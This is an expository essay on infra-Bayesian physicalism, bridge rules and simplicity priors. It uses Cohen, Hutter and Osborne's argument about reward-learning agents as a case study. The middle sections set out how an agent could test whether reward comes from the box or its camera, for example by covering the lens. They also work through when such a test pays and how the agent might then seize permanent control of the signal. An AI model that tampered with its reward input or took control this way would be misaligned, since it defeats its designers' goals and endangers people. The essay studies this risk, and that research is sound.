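# Infra-Bayesian physicalism, bridge rules and the prior weight of reward-based goals

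## Why an ideal agent needs a rule for where it is in the world

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason about a world that contains it. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel published it in 2021. Most formal theories of agency place the agent outside the world, observing it through a fixed set of inputs. Such an agent needs both the laws of physics and a rule specifying which part of the physical world supplies its inputs. The rule makes the agent's description of the world longer and, by the usual standard of simplicity, less probable. Kosoy and Appel remove the rule by having the agent, which knows its own program, look for the places in the universe where that program is running.

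The change may matter for goals as well as beliefs. An agent that learns from reward has to guess whether the reward depends on the signal it receives or on the state of the world that people meant the signal to indicate. The signal is closer to the agent's inputs, so a rule that ties the agent to its inputs could bias the guess. Whether it does, and whether removing the rule changes the bias, depends on how ideal agents weigh hypotheses.

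### The agent and its prior

Most of this work starts from the model of an agent in Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and the agent's task is to find the policy that brings the largest sum of rewards. Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two computers joined by two tapes, one carrying actions and the other carrying observations and rewards. Each computer also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

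The agent could calculate the best policy if it knew its environment, but it doesn't, so it needs a way to weigh possible environments before it has seen much. The usual choice is a simplicity prior, which gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2^−K, where K is its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. If a 100-bit hypothesis and a 110-bit hypothesis both fit everything the agent has seen, the longer one is 2^10, or 1,024, times less probable. Further evidence can offset this difference. Each time the longer hypothesis correctly predicts with certainty an observation to which the shorter one assigned a probability of 1/2, the ratio halves, so after ten such observations the two are equally probable.

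AIXI is the agent that results from putting this prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, into Hutter's model. Its forecast is a weighted sum over every computable environment ν:

ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(observations and rewards | actions)

AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the history grows and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the mixture. The sum is uncomputable, so no computer can run AIXI, and theorists use it as a limit. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call it the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, because no other agent collects more expected reward when averaged over all computable environments using this prior's weights. They point out that the prior covers reward functions as well as environments. A shorter account of what produces reward therefore starts with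 exponentially more weight than a longer one.

Description length depends on the programming language. Adding an interpreter of fixed size turns a program in one language into a program in another, so theorists often ignore the choice of language, though Genewein and colleagues warn that it may matter in practice. An interpreter can easily take more than ten bits, so small differences in description length, K, mean little unless we specify the language.

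AIXI is also the standard example of a Cartesian agent, one modeled as separate from its environment and connected to it only through actions and observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) report a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same material, and no fixed boundary separates her from it. Real machines are in Emmy's position. Single-agent reinforcement learning still typically assumes that the agent and its environment are cleanly separated, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), but this assumption fails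 when the environment contains a second AIXI, because AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments simpler than itself.

Researchers have found repairs for that last failure. Wyeth and Hutter favour a version of AIXI whose hypotheses may consult a "reflective oracle", which lets them include agents as powerful as AIXI. But a hypothesis is still a rule for the agent's own stream of actions and observations, which creates a separate difficulty. Wyeth and Hutter mention infra-Bayesian physicalism as a more extreme departure and leave it aside.

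### Physics plus a bridge rule

A physical theory describes fields and particles, but it has no term for a particular robot's camera. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, in episode *14* of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of turning one's head two degrees to the right. Quantum field theory may govern everything that happens, but it is not phrased in terms of what the eyes will then see. The laws of physics alone are therefore not a candidate hypothesis for a Cartesian agent. The agent also needs a bridge rule, which translates the physical description into its observations and its actions back into physics. Both parts count toward the hypothesis's length, so physics of K₁ bits with a bridge rule of K₂ bits gets a prior weight of about 2^−(K₁+K₂).

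Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, had already formalized much of this. He defines a complete theory as a pair of programs, one that generates the universe and one that extracts an observer's data from it. Of all the pairs that reproduce the data so far, one should choose the pair with the smallest total length. An example shows why the second program's length has to be included. A very short program can write the binary numbers one after another in an endless string (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), and that string contains every finite pattern, including a complete digital record of our universe. But the program predicts nothing without the position where that record begins, and specifying the position takes about as many bits as the record itself.

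The location cost is the number of bits needed to specify which part of the world is the agent or its input. Hutter estimated it at about 111 bits for a human being, with about 75 to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 to pick out one person among seven billion. He called these location penalties tiny. For comparison, he guessed that a program for known physics would take some 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that (about 16,000 bits) in its shortest form.

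Those 111 bits encode only an address in a list of stars, planets and people, though. A program that starts from quantum fields has to define what a star or a person is before it can number them, and it must then turn the state of an eye or a camera chip into a stream of data. Hutter's second program does this work, but he leaves it out of his count. Kosoy meant the whole translation when she called it "something monstrous" in the interview with Filan, and she and Appel think that the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. The two estimates do not contradict each other, because they measure different quantities, and both are guesses, because neither side has written the program out.

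The term dates from around 2013, when Rob Bensinger and others around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, wrote about "bridge hypotheses". These were part of a problem they named naturalized induction, which is how to design a reasoner that treats its own computations as events in the world. Bensinger's toy example was an agent that lives on a grid of nine tiles and sees only colours. One hypothesis matches each colour to one kind of tile and needs fairly complicated laws for how the tiles change. Another has simpler laws but adds a quirk of perception that makes grey tiles to the north look black. Both fit what the agent has seen, but they give different predictions about what it will see next.

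So an agent can simplify its physics by complicating its bridge rule, or the reverse. Bensinger warned that if the penalty for complicated bridges is too small, an agent can believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each correspond to some elaborate experience, and that if the penalty is too large, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations.

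### What goes wrong for the Cartesian agent

Kosoy and Appel start from the reason for having a simplicity prior. Scientists prefer simple theories because the world seems to follow simple laws. But the hypothesis a Cartesian agent has to learn is not simple, because the bridge rule may make up most of its length. It is then unclear why a preference for short hypotheses should lead the agent to the truth. The prior also gives weight to strange possibilities. A bridge rule that reads observations off a clump of dust in outer space is about as long as one that reads them off a robot's computer, so before it has any data, the agent finds it about as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the robot. It needs a lot of experience to tell such possibilities apart.

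Their best-known example is a towel thrown over the robot's camera, which turns every pixel black. For the agent this event is extremely simple, because "all pixels black" is a short description of an observation. In physical terms it is complicated, because it involves a particular piece of cloth and a particular device that has no special place in the laws of physics. One possible hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a new value. A physicist would reject this at once, but the Cartesian agent cannot, because its bridge rule already defines the pixels and so an exception that refers to them makes the hypothesis barely more complex.

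Suppose the exception adds 20 bits. The hypothesis then starts out about a million times less probable than plain physics. It may still be too likely to be safe, because both hypotheses predict the same things until the towel falls, so nothing the agent sees before then can make the exception less probable relative to plain physics. The agent can also frame many other exceptions of similar length, each with its own consequences. Stating the same exception in purely physical terms would require defining that one camera in terms of fields. If that definition took thousands of bits, the exception would have negligible weight from the start.

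A Cartesian agent also cannot use its own existence as evidence, because it takes that existence for granted. People count it in a theory's favour if it explains how they came to exist, and they use such theories to make predictions. Anyone who accepts evolution, for example, will expect heavy use of antibiotics to breed resistant bacteria. Kosoy told Filan that Cartesian agents cannot reason this way at all. That seems too strong, because the physics inside a Cartesian hypothesis can run from the big bang onward, and an agent could learn about evolution from fossils or from bacteria in a dish. But if two hypotheses are equally long and predict the same observations, the agent gives them equal weight, even if one makes agents like itself likely and the other makes them a fluke. Bensinger described a similar problem with the end of the agent's life. AIXI may drop an anvil on its own head to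 see what happens, because its hypotheses always predict some further observation.

Kosoy and Appel also worry that complex bridge rules leave an agent open to manipulation by simulators, who could simulate a world with a simpler bridge rule.

### Are the extra bits worth worrying about?

Kosoy and Appel themselves state the standard objection to this argument, which is that a little evidence makes up for extra description length. By the arithmetic of the 100-bit and 110-bit hypotheses, a predictor a thousand bits longer than its rivals needs about a thousand bits of evidence to overtake them, and a single camera image can hold far more than that. On this view, a bridge rule of a few hundred or even a few thousand bits delays the agent only briefly, at the start of its life.

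They first reply that the arithmetic holds for an ideal predictor that can weigh every hypothesis at once, but practical algorithms must evaluate hypotheses one by one, and there are many more long hypotheses than short ones. Learning by acting can also be much slower than learning by watching. Kosoy and Appel imagine a game in which the agent must enter an n-digit password and gets a reward only if the password is right. A six-digit decimal password takes 20 bits to write down, but an agent that guesses will need half a million tries on average, because each failure rules out only one candidate. The number of tries grows exponentially with the length of the password.

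The example shows that a short description can take a long time to learn, but it is less clear that bridge rules resemble passwords. A camera gives the agent feedback at every moment, and a wrong idea of where the camera is will usually produce wrong predictions straight away, so the agent should be able to reject many bad bridge rules together. Learning would be slow if a bad bridge rule's errors showed up only after some unusual sequence of actions.

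The other part of the reply is stronger because it applies even to the ideal predictor. Data quickly eliminate the hypotheses that predict badly. The few that remain predict well and agree almost all the time, and the evidence that would separate them may be slow to arrive. The standard guarantee limits the total prediction error but not the harm that an error can do, so a single error can still lead to an action that nobody can undo.

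A cautious agent might try to protect itself by acting only when all hypotheses above some probability threshold agree. The threshold has to be low enough to include the true hypothesis. If a long bridge rule makes the true hypothesis 500 bits longer than a harmful rival, the threshold must admit hypotheses with 2^500 times less prior probability than the rival, and the agent then also has to consider an enormous number of absurd hypotheses. The extra bits matter here, even though the agent could have learned them from data, because it needs to be right before it sees the observation that distinguishes the two hypotheses. The same problem can arise with two hypotheses about what produces an agent's reward, when they agree on every reward so far and differ only if someone interferes with the signal.

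## Two rival models of where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) based an argument about advanced AI on such a pair of hypotheses in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. People send it a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

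### The box and the camera

Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. No such box exists, but they assume one to set aside the problem of measuring what people value. The number reaches the agent through a camera pointed at the box and a character-recognition program that reads the image. The agent's computer treats the result as reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, because nobody can give it a finished program for the real world the way a programmer can give a chess program the rules of chess.

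Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Reward equals the number the box displays in the distal model and the number the camera records in the proximal model. The names refer to distance from the agent's computation, and some models lie closer still, such as one in which reward equals the number on the wire behind the character-recognition program. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same and both models predict every reward equally well, so even a million rewards leave the ratio between the models' probabilities unchanged.

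The agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6, so that the camera sees only the sheet. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The computer delivers 0.9, because it has access to the box only through the camera. Any such experiment will favour the proximal model for the same reason. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a version in which a camera looks for smiling people and the agent glues a photograph of one over the lens.

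### From two models to a dangerous agent

Cohen and his co-authors argue from six assumptions that an advanced agent would run this experiment, adopt the proximal model and then try to secure permanent control over what the camera sees. It could always use more energy to guard the camera against people, asteroids and other threats, so it would compete with humanity for every resource.

The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. If we can think of the proximal model, so can the agent. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays of each game working out what produces the score.

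The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen thinks ordinary progress would produce such agents, but he has designed one that does not satisfy the assumption. It considers several plausible models of the world, judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result for it, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad. The fourth assumption is that, according to both models, the agent would lose little reward by running the test. This is doubtful for an agent that cares only about the near future, because the test takes up a larger share of the time that matters to it.

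The last two assumptions are about the agent's power, so they affect how much damage it could do. The first is that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, such as taking permanent control of the reward signal. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win. The third assumption is the one that concerns the agent's prior.

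### When the distal model starts far ahead

The third assumption is that the agent has no large inductive bias against the proximal model, where an inductive bias is a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen stresses that the agent only has to find the proximal model plausible enough not to dismiss it without evidence, and need not favour it. He and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that an agent without "strong innate convictions" about such details should take both models seriously.

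Cohen's own counterexample is an agent that has only seen chess boards. Its distal model is that the world is a chess board and that winning brings reward. The proximal model has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell in that computer that records who won. The proximal model needs a much longer description, so the agent would treat the distal model as settled. It would also struggle to test the proximal model, because it can only move pieces.

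Cohen expects the third assumption to hold for most agents that do economically useful work, because they must model the real world anyway. An agent that already understands cameras and computers needs little extra to represent the possibility that its reward depends on one. Pre-trained models of the world would make this easier still. The essay's estimates are deliberately tilted towards human survival. Cohen supposes that many groups run very advanced agents without taking precautions against this problem, and gives a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of those agents and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%.

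The essay also argues more generally that an agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, which would make it less competent. This argument works better against a broad bias than against one limited to this pair of models. The two models give the same predictions about every ordinary reward, so an agent with the narrow bias would predict and plan as well as its rivals until something came between the box and the camera, and competition between agents would not eliminate the bias.

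To lengthen the proximal model, the Hear This Idea interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen imagined a button that marks a reward as void. The distal model can stay the same, but the proximal model becomes "reward equals what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". With enough complications of this kind, the agent might never consider the proximal model. Cohen offered this as an idea for others to investigate.

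If pressing the button only deletes the reward from the agent's record, the original proximal model still fits, because the agent never compares its prediction with anything at those moments. The model needs an extra clause only if pressing it signals to the agent that the number on the sheet was wrong. Even then the clause may be short, since the signal is one of the agent's own inputs and so is easy to refer to.

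Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, had already tried to build a bias into the prior. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator who types in its rewards, and it cares only about rewards that arrive before the operator leaves, which ends the session. It might still suspect that its true reward is whatever number the computer has stored, in which case it could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the stored number. The prior therefore multiplies the weight of each model by β^ℓ, where β is less than 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to compute what happens during a session. Keeping track of the outside world during the session takes extra memory, so models in which outside tampering increases reward get less weight. Assuming that every sufficiently accurate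 harmful model needs more memory than the true one, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on a harmless model approaches 1.

This approach relies on the sealed room. The magic box reports on the whole world, so a distal model of its number also has to account for outside events, and the same penalty would apply to the model the designers want.

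### The comparison in bits

For an agent with a simplicity prior, the bias is a difference between two description lengths. A Cartesian agent's bridge rule must produce the rewards as well as the other observations. Suppose the two hypotheses share everything except the part that produces the reward, and let K₀ be the length of what they share. In the distal hypothesis, the remaining part finds the box in the physical description and reads its display, which takes K_box bits. In the proximal hypothesis, it finds the agent's input wire and reads the number there, which takes K_wire bits. The prior weights are then about 2^−(K₀ + K_box) and 2^−(K₀ + K_wire), so

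log₂(proximal weight / distal weight) = K_box − K_wire

The length of physics drops out, however great it is. So do the data, as long as the box and the signal agree.

As an invented example, if the rule for the wire takes 100 bits and the rule for the box takes 120, the proximal model starts out 2^20 (about a million) times more probable than the distal one. If the two lengths are swapped, the distal model has the same advantage.

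Nobody has written out either rule, so which one is shorter is open to argument. The bridge rule already defines the camera's pixels, which is why an exception about black pixels added little description length in the towel example. A proximal rule can reuse that definition and add only a way of reading a number from an image. A distal rule has to specify which object in the world is the box, and locating it adds new description length. This suggests that the proximal rule is shorter.

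The advantage may be small, though. An agent that predicts its camera images by tracking objects in a room may already have the box in its model and could then refer to it in a few bits. The choice of programming language could also create or remove a 20-bit difference. However, the proximal model gains weight from having several versions, such as the camera, the wire and a memory cell. Three versions of equal length have the same total weight as one that is about 1.6 bits shorter.

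The formula does not cover the chess agent, because the agent's two hypotheses share no physics. The distal one needs only the rules of chess, while the proximal one needs a world with a computer in it. If physics takes 16,000 bits, as in Hutter's lower guess, the distal model could be thousands of bits shorter. This large inductive bias arises only because the agent can explain everything it sees without physics.

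### When a test is worth its cost

If the proximal model has much more prior weight than the distal model, the agent doesn't need the test with the sheet of paper and will plan to control the signal from the beginning. The test matters when the distal model has more weight or the two are close.

Let p be the probability of the proximal model, c the reward that the agent gives up by testing, and g the extra reward it could collect over the rest of its life if it learned that the proximal model was true. An agent that would otherwise act on the distal model should test if

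p × g > c

Suppose that a reward arrives every second, that improving the world brings an average of 0.9, and that a covered camera would bring 1 if the proximal model is true. An agent that knows the proximal model is true can then gain an extra 0.1 per second. Suppose that testing the models requires giving up one reward. If the two models are equally probable, the test is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than the next 20 seconds. If the distal model is favored by 20 bits, the proximal model's probability is about one in a million, and the agent must care about more than the next 10.5 million seconds, or about four months. In Hear This Idea, Cohen gave an extreme case in which one model is a billion times more likely and the agent cares only about its next five rewards, so it could expect to gain at most five billionths of a reward from a test.

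The lead that the distal model needs grows only with the logarithm of the agent's horizon. With the same rewards and the same loss from testing, 42 bits would be enough to stop an agent that plans a million years ahead from testing. If the test loses the agent a thousandth of a reward, the figure rises by ten bits. These numbers are small compared with the likely length of a bridge rule, so a fairly modest difference between two long programs could make the third assumption fail.

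Even so, a lead of this size prevents only deliberate tests. A poster with a number on it might fall in front of the camera and give the agent the same evidence without a test. If the distal model assigns a probability of about one in a thousand to the camera misreporting the box, each wrong number reduces its lead over a proximal model that predicted the number by about ten bits. Two such accidents would cancel a 20-bit lead, and five would cancel a 42-bit lead. A designer who relies on the prior must also keep the camera's view clear or make the distal model's lead much larger.

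### What the agent believes and what it is trying to achieve

So far we have assumed that the agent maximizes reward and have asked only what it believes about reward. *AIXI* is such an agent, and so is the agent in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which always aims to maximize the reward it receives but must learn what causes that reward. For such an agent, beliefs about reward explain much of the behavior that we would usually attribute to goals.

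Cohen and colleagues made the connection exact in a 2019 paper. They say that a model that predicts rewards "models" a feature of the real world, such as the number on the box, if its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as the feature's actual values for every possible sequence of actions. Maximizing reward within that model is identical to maximizing the feature in the real world. On Hear This Idea, Cohen said he would describe a chess agent as believing that reward comes from winning, while someone else would say that it just wants to win. He said the two descriptions mean the same thing if the agent is completely convinced.

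The equivalence ends once the agent can revise its beliefs. Suppose one agent maximizes reward and believes the distal model, while another has the goal of a high number on the box. They behave alike until a sheet of paper covers the camera. The first agent then learns that its reward depends on the camera and directs its efforts there. The second learns that its reward signal can be wrong, but it still wants a high number on the box and now has a reason to keep the camera's view clear.

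In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) gives a way to measure what the first agent loses. He divides each sensor into settings that the agent controls and conditions that belong to the environment, such as whether something blocks the view. He then proves that an agent can predict a quantity perfectly while learning nothing about the hidden state of the world, by overwriting the quantity before predicting it. An agent that keeps a sheet marked "1" in front of its camera can predict every reward, but its uncertainty about the box need not fall at all. Csaky measures this uncertainty in bits, which here measure what the observations leave unknown, not description length.

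The Hear This Idea interviewer raised an objection from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained agent may not pursue reward at all. Training uses reward to select which agents survive, and the survivors need not care about reward. Cohen replied that an agent in an unfamiliar game must treat some observation as evidence of what it should accomplish, and that it can interfere with that observation. His reply shows that a capable agent needs to learn from a signal, but not that it ultimately pursues the signal. For example, a doctor uses a thermometer to find out whether a patient has a fever and gains nothing by cooling the thermometer. The argument from the box and the camera is strongest for agents that optimize the signal by definition. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term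 "reinforcement learning agent" in this sense. It distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the agent's designers had in mind.

A simplicity prior could therefore apply to models of reward or to goals. A prior over models of reward is part of how the agent forms its beliefs, and evidence can overturn it. A prior over goals would describe which goals a design or training process is likely to produce, perhaps with more weight on those that take fewer bits to write down. A goal makes no predictions, so no experiment with a sheet of paper can count against it.

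## How the bridge transform decides which computations a universe runs

The comparison of the box and the wire relied on a bridge rule that already defines the agent's inputs. Hypotheses in infra-Bayesian physicalism instead describe a physical world and how it depends on the outputs of programs. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform determines from this description which programs the world runs, including the agent's own. The transform requires a kind of uncertainty that a single probability distribution cannot express.

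### Sets of distributions

An agent with Knightian uncertainty uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each option by the distribution that gives it the worst expected outcome. In an earlier interview with Filan, Kosoy described the simplest case, in which the probability of an event is an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Suppose the event is rain, getting wet means a loss of 10, and carrying an umbrella means a loss of 4. Without the umbrella, the expected loss is between 3 and 4.5. The agent compares the worst case, 4.5, with 4 and takes the umbrella. An agent that used the middle of the interval, 0.375, would expect a loss of 3.75 without the umbrella and leave it behind.

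Averaging over the set would lose caution, and it could also keep the agent from learning regularities in its world. For example, a world might produce an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent could compute. The set of all distributions in which the even bits are 0 captures this regularity without predicting the odd bits. Any average over the set does predict the odd bits, probably wrongly. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with an ordinary prior may then fail to learn even the regular half of the sequence. An agent inside its world always faces some version of this problem, because it cannot hold a complete model of something that includes itself.

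Infra-Bayesianism is the general theory of agents that learn and act using sets of probability distributions alongside ordinary probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version, for simple repeated decisions. Its agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. A classical mixture averages them using prior weights, while a Knightian mixture pools their sets without weights, and the agent judges its options by the worst case in the pool. If every set has only one distribution and every mixture is classical, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, the infra-Bayesian agent had lower worst-case regret (the reward missed compared with the best policy) than ordinary learners. Physicalist agents also use both kinds of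 uncertainty, with prior weights between hypotheses and worst cases within each one.

The physicalist theory makes one change to the sets. Their members are contributions, which are like probability distributions except that the numbers may add up to less than 1. The set must be closed and convex, so it includes the average of any two members. It must also include every contribution that results from lowering a member's numbers. For a loss f that is never negative, the expected loss is the largest that any member gives:

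Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) · f(x)

The lowered members never change this maximum, but they let the agent suppose that something is true. To suppose that a program outputs 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that give no weight to other outputs. It drops a distribution with 0.7 on output 0 and 0.3 on output 1 but keeps the same distribution with the 0.3 deleted, and the missing 0.3 adds nothing to the expected loss.

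### Programs, physics and the link between them

The computational universe, Γ, is the set of possible assignments of outputs to programs. If R is the set of programs and Σ is the set of outputs a program can return, then

Γ = Σ^R

Ten programs that each return 0 or 1 give a Γ with 2^10 = 1,024 elements. Each element y specifies what all ten return. Most elements are mathematically false, but an agent that cannot run every program does not know which ones. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later exposition and revision of the theory, uses the example of 7×9, which is 63 in some elements of Γ and 16 or 42 in others. Elements also assign outputs to programs that never finish. Kosoy told Filan that this is harmless because the agent can never see evidence for or against the invented output.

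Φ is the set of possible physical states, and each state x is a complete history of the physical world. Each hypothesis has its own Φ. One might describe the world as quantum fields, and another as a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Nothing in Φ has to refer to an agent or a camera.

A physicalist hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about computations and the physical world. Formally, it is a set of contributions on pairs (y, x), and at least one of these contributions sums to exactly 1. For example, an agent may not know what a program will return or which digit the computer running it will display, but still believe that the two will match. Kosoy calls this link entanglement, though it is unrelated to quantum physics. A hypothesis without any entanglement gives the agent no reason to think that the world runs one program rather than another.

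### When a program counts as running

Kosoy's informal criterion is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. The computer with the screen meets this criterion because a different result would change the digit on the screen. Many things that are not computers also meet it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* counts 7×9 as computed if someone multiplies it in their head or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. If a hypothesis includes the fact that one program always returns the opposite of another, a world that runs either of them runs both.

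The bridge transform expresses the criterion with a third variable, α, which is a subset of Γ. It contains every assignment of outputs compatible with what the physical world settles about computations. A program is realized if all the elements of α give it the same output, and unrealized if α leaves every output open. In intermediate cases, the world might settle only the last digit of a product, or a relation between programs. For example, suppose a lamp lights up only when two programs return the same bit. When it is lit, α contains the assignments 00 and 11, so neither program is realized, but the world settles that their outputs match.

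Definition 1.1 in Kosoy and Appel's theory says which sets α a hypothesis allows. The transform takes Θ, a belief about pairs (y, x), and returns Br(Θ), a belief about triples (y, α, x). Written out in full, a contribution θ on these triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if

(1) θ(y, α, x) = 0 whenever y is not in α, and

(2) for every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where θₛ(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), summed over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ is in α.

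Condition (1) requires the actual outputs to be compatible with the facts that physics settles. Condition (2) covers every rule s that replaces one assignment of outputs with another while leaving α and the physical state alone. The hypothesis must allow whatever remains after applying s and deleting every case in which the new outputs contradict α. So program outputs may change freely as long as the facts settled by physics stay the same.

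In the screen example, suppose the program returns 0 and the screen shows 0. To test whether the program could be unrealized, let α = {0, 1} and let s change every output to 1. The program then returns 1 while the screen still shows 0, which the hypothesis rules out, so this α fails. With α = {0}, the changed output is outside α, so the definition deletes it. This leaves a contribution that is zero everywhere, which every hypothesis allows, so α = {0} passes and the program is realized. If the screen is replaced with a stone that looks the same whatever the program returns, α = {0, 1} passes, because the hypothesis allows the stone with either output.

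Kosoy and Appel say that most of the case for this definition comes from its mathematical properties, not from the intuition behind it. The definition lets the functions s scramble the outputs of all programs at once, which looks arbitrary because Γ has a natural structure in which each program has its own output. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to quantum measurements, raises doubts about allowing every such function, but its results might still hold under a narrower choice. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes looking for a list of desirable properties that only one transform could satisfy. Without such a result, another reasonable definition might imply that different programs run.

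### A lamp that depends partly on a program

The dependence can also be a matter of degree. Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and a nearby lamp is either green or red. The lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the program returns 0 and 0.3 if it returns 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
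| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is half the sum of the differences between them:

d = ½ (|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6

Definition 1.1 limits how much weight a contribution can place on the program being unrealized, that is, on α = {0, 1}. Let g be the part of this weight with a green lamp and r the part with a red one. If s changes every output to 0, all of this weight is kept, because 0 is in α, and it cannot exceed the values in the first row of the table, so g is at most 0.9 and r is at most 0.1. If s changes every output to 1, the same holds for the second row, so g is at most 0.3 and r is at most 0.7. Both limits apply, so g is at most 0.3, r is at most 0.1 and the total is at most 0.4.

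*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves in Proposition 2.6 that, for any pair of distributions, the highest probability that the program is unrealized is exactly 1 − d. This probability is 1 if the two rows are identical and 0 if no colour is possible under both outputs, in which case the program is certainly running.

The 0.4 is the largest fraction of the time that the lamp can ignore the program and still match the table. Suppose that the lamp ignores the program 40% of the time, turning green with probability 0.75, and otherwise displays the output, with green for 0 and red for 1. The probability of green is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 if the output is 1, as in the table.

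However, the lamp could produce the same table if it ran the program every time but had a faulty bulb that sometimes showed the wrong colour. The transform allows for this too, since 0.4 is only a maximum.

Total variation distance depends on whether two physical outcomes differ, not by how much. A program that moves a pointer by a nanometre therefore counts as fully realized if Φ distinguishes positions that finely. As the movement shrinks, the program stays fully realized until the movement reaches zero. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for finite sets, a small change in the hypothesis makes only a small change in the transform. The pointer example shows why this fails when physical quantities are continuous.

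### Why one distribution is not enough

In the lamp example, Θ contains a distribution in which the output is certainly 0, another in which it is certainly 1, and every distribution in between. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has only one distribution, and the transform doesn't work in that case.

In the stone example with a single program, Γ = {0, 1} and there is one physical state. If the agent is certain that the program returns 0, α = {0, 1} fails because a function s that changes the output to 1 produces a case to which Θ gives no weight. Only α = {0} passes, so the program counts as running even though the stone has nothing to do with the program.

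Replacing certainty with even odds does not help much. Let u be the weight that a contribution places on α = {0, 1}, a the weight on α = {0} and b the weight on α = {1}. Changing every output to 0 leaves u + a, which can't exceed the 1/2 that Θ gives to output 0. Changing every output to 1 leaves u + b, which can't exceed 1/2 either. Adding the two limits gives

2u + a + b ≤ 1

In a full probability distribution u + a + b = 1, so u must be 0 and the program is certainly running. A contribution can put weight on the program being unrealized, but no more than the amount by which its total falls short of 1. With complete Knightian uncertainty the two limits are 1 instead of 1/2, so u can be 1, which is sensible for a stone. The same argument works for any number of programs, because condition (2) counts the weight on a set α once for each of its elements.

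If the agent is certain of a program's output, supposing a different one also stops making sense. Suppose it is certain that the program returns 0 and considers what would happen if it returned 1. The only contribution left is zero everywhere, so the expected loss is 0, the best possible. An agent that compared its own possible outputs this way would prefer whichever one it was certain it would never produce. If it has Knightian uncertainty about the output, each supposition leaves a full distribution, so the comparison is meaningful.

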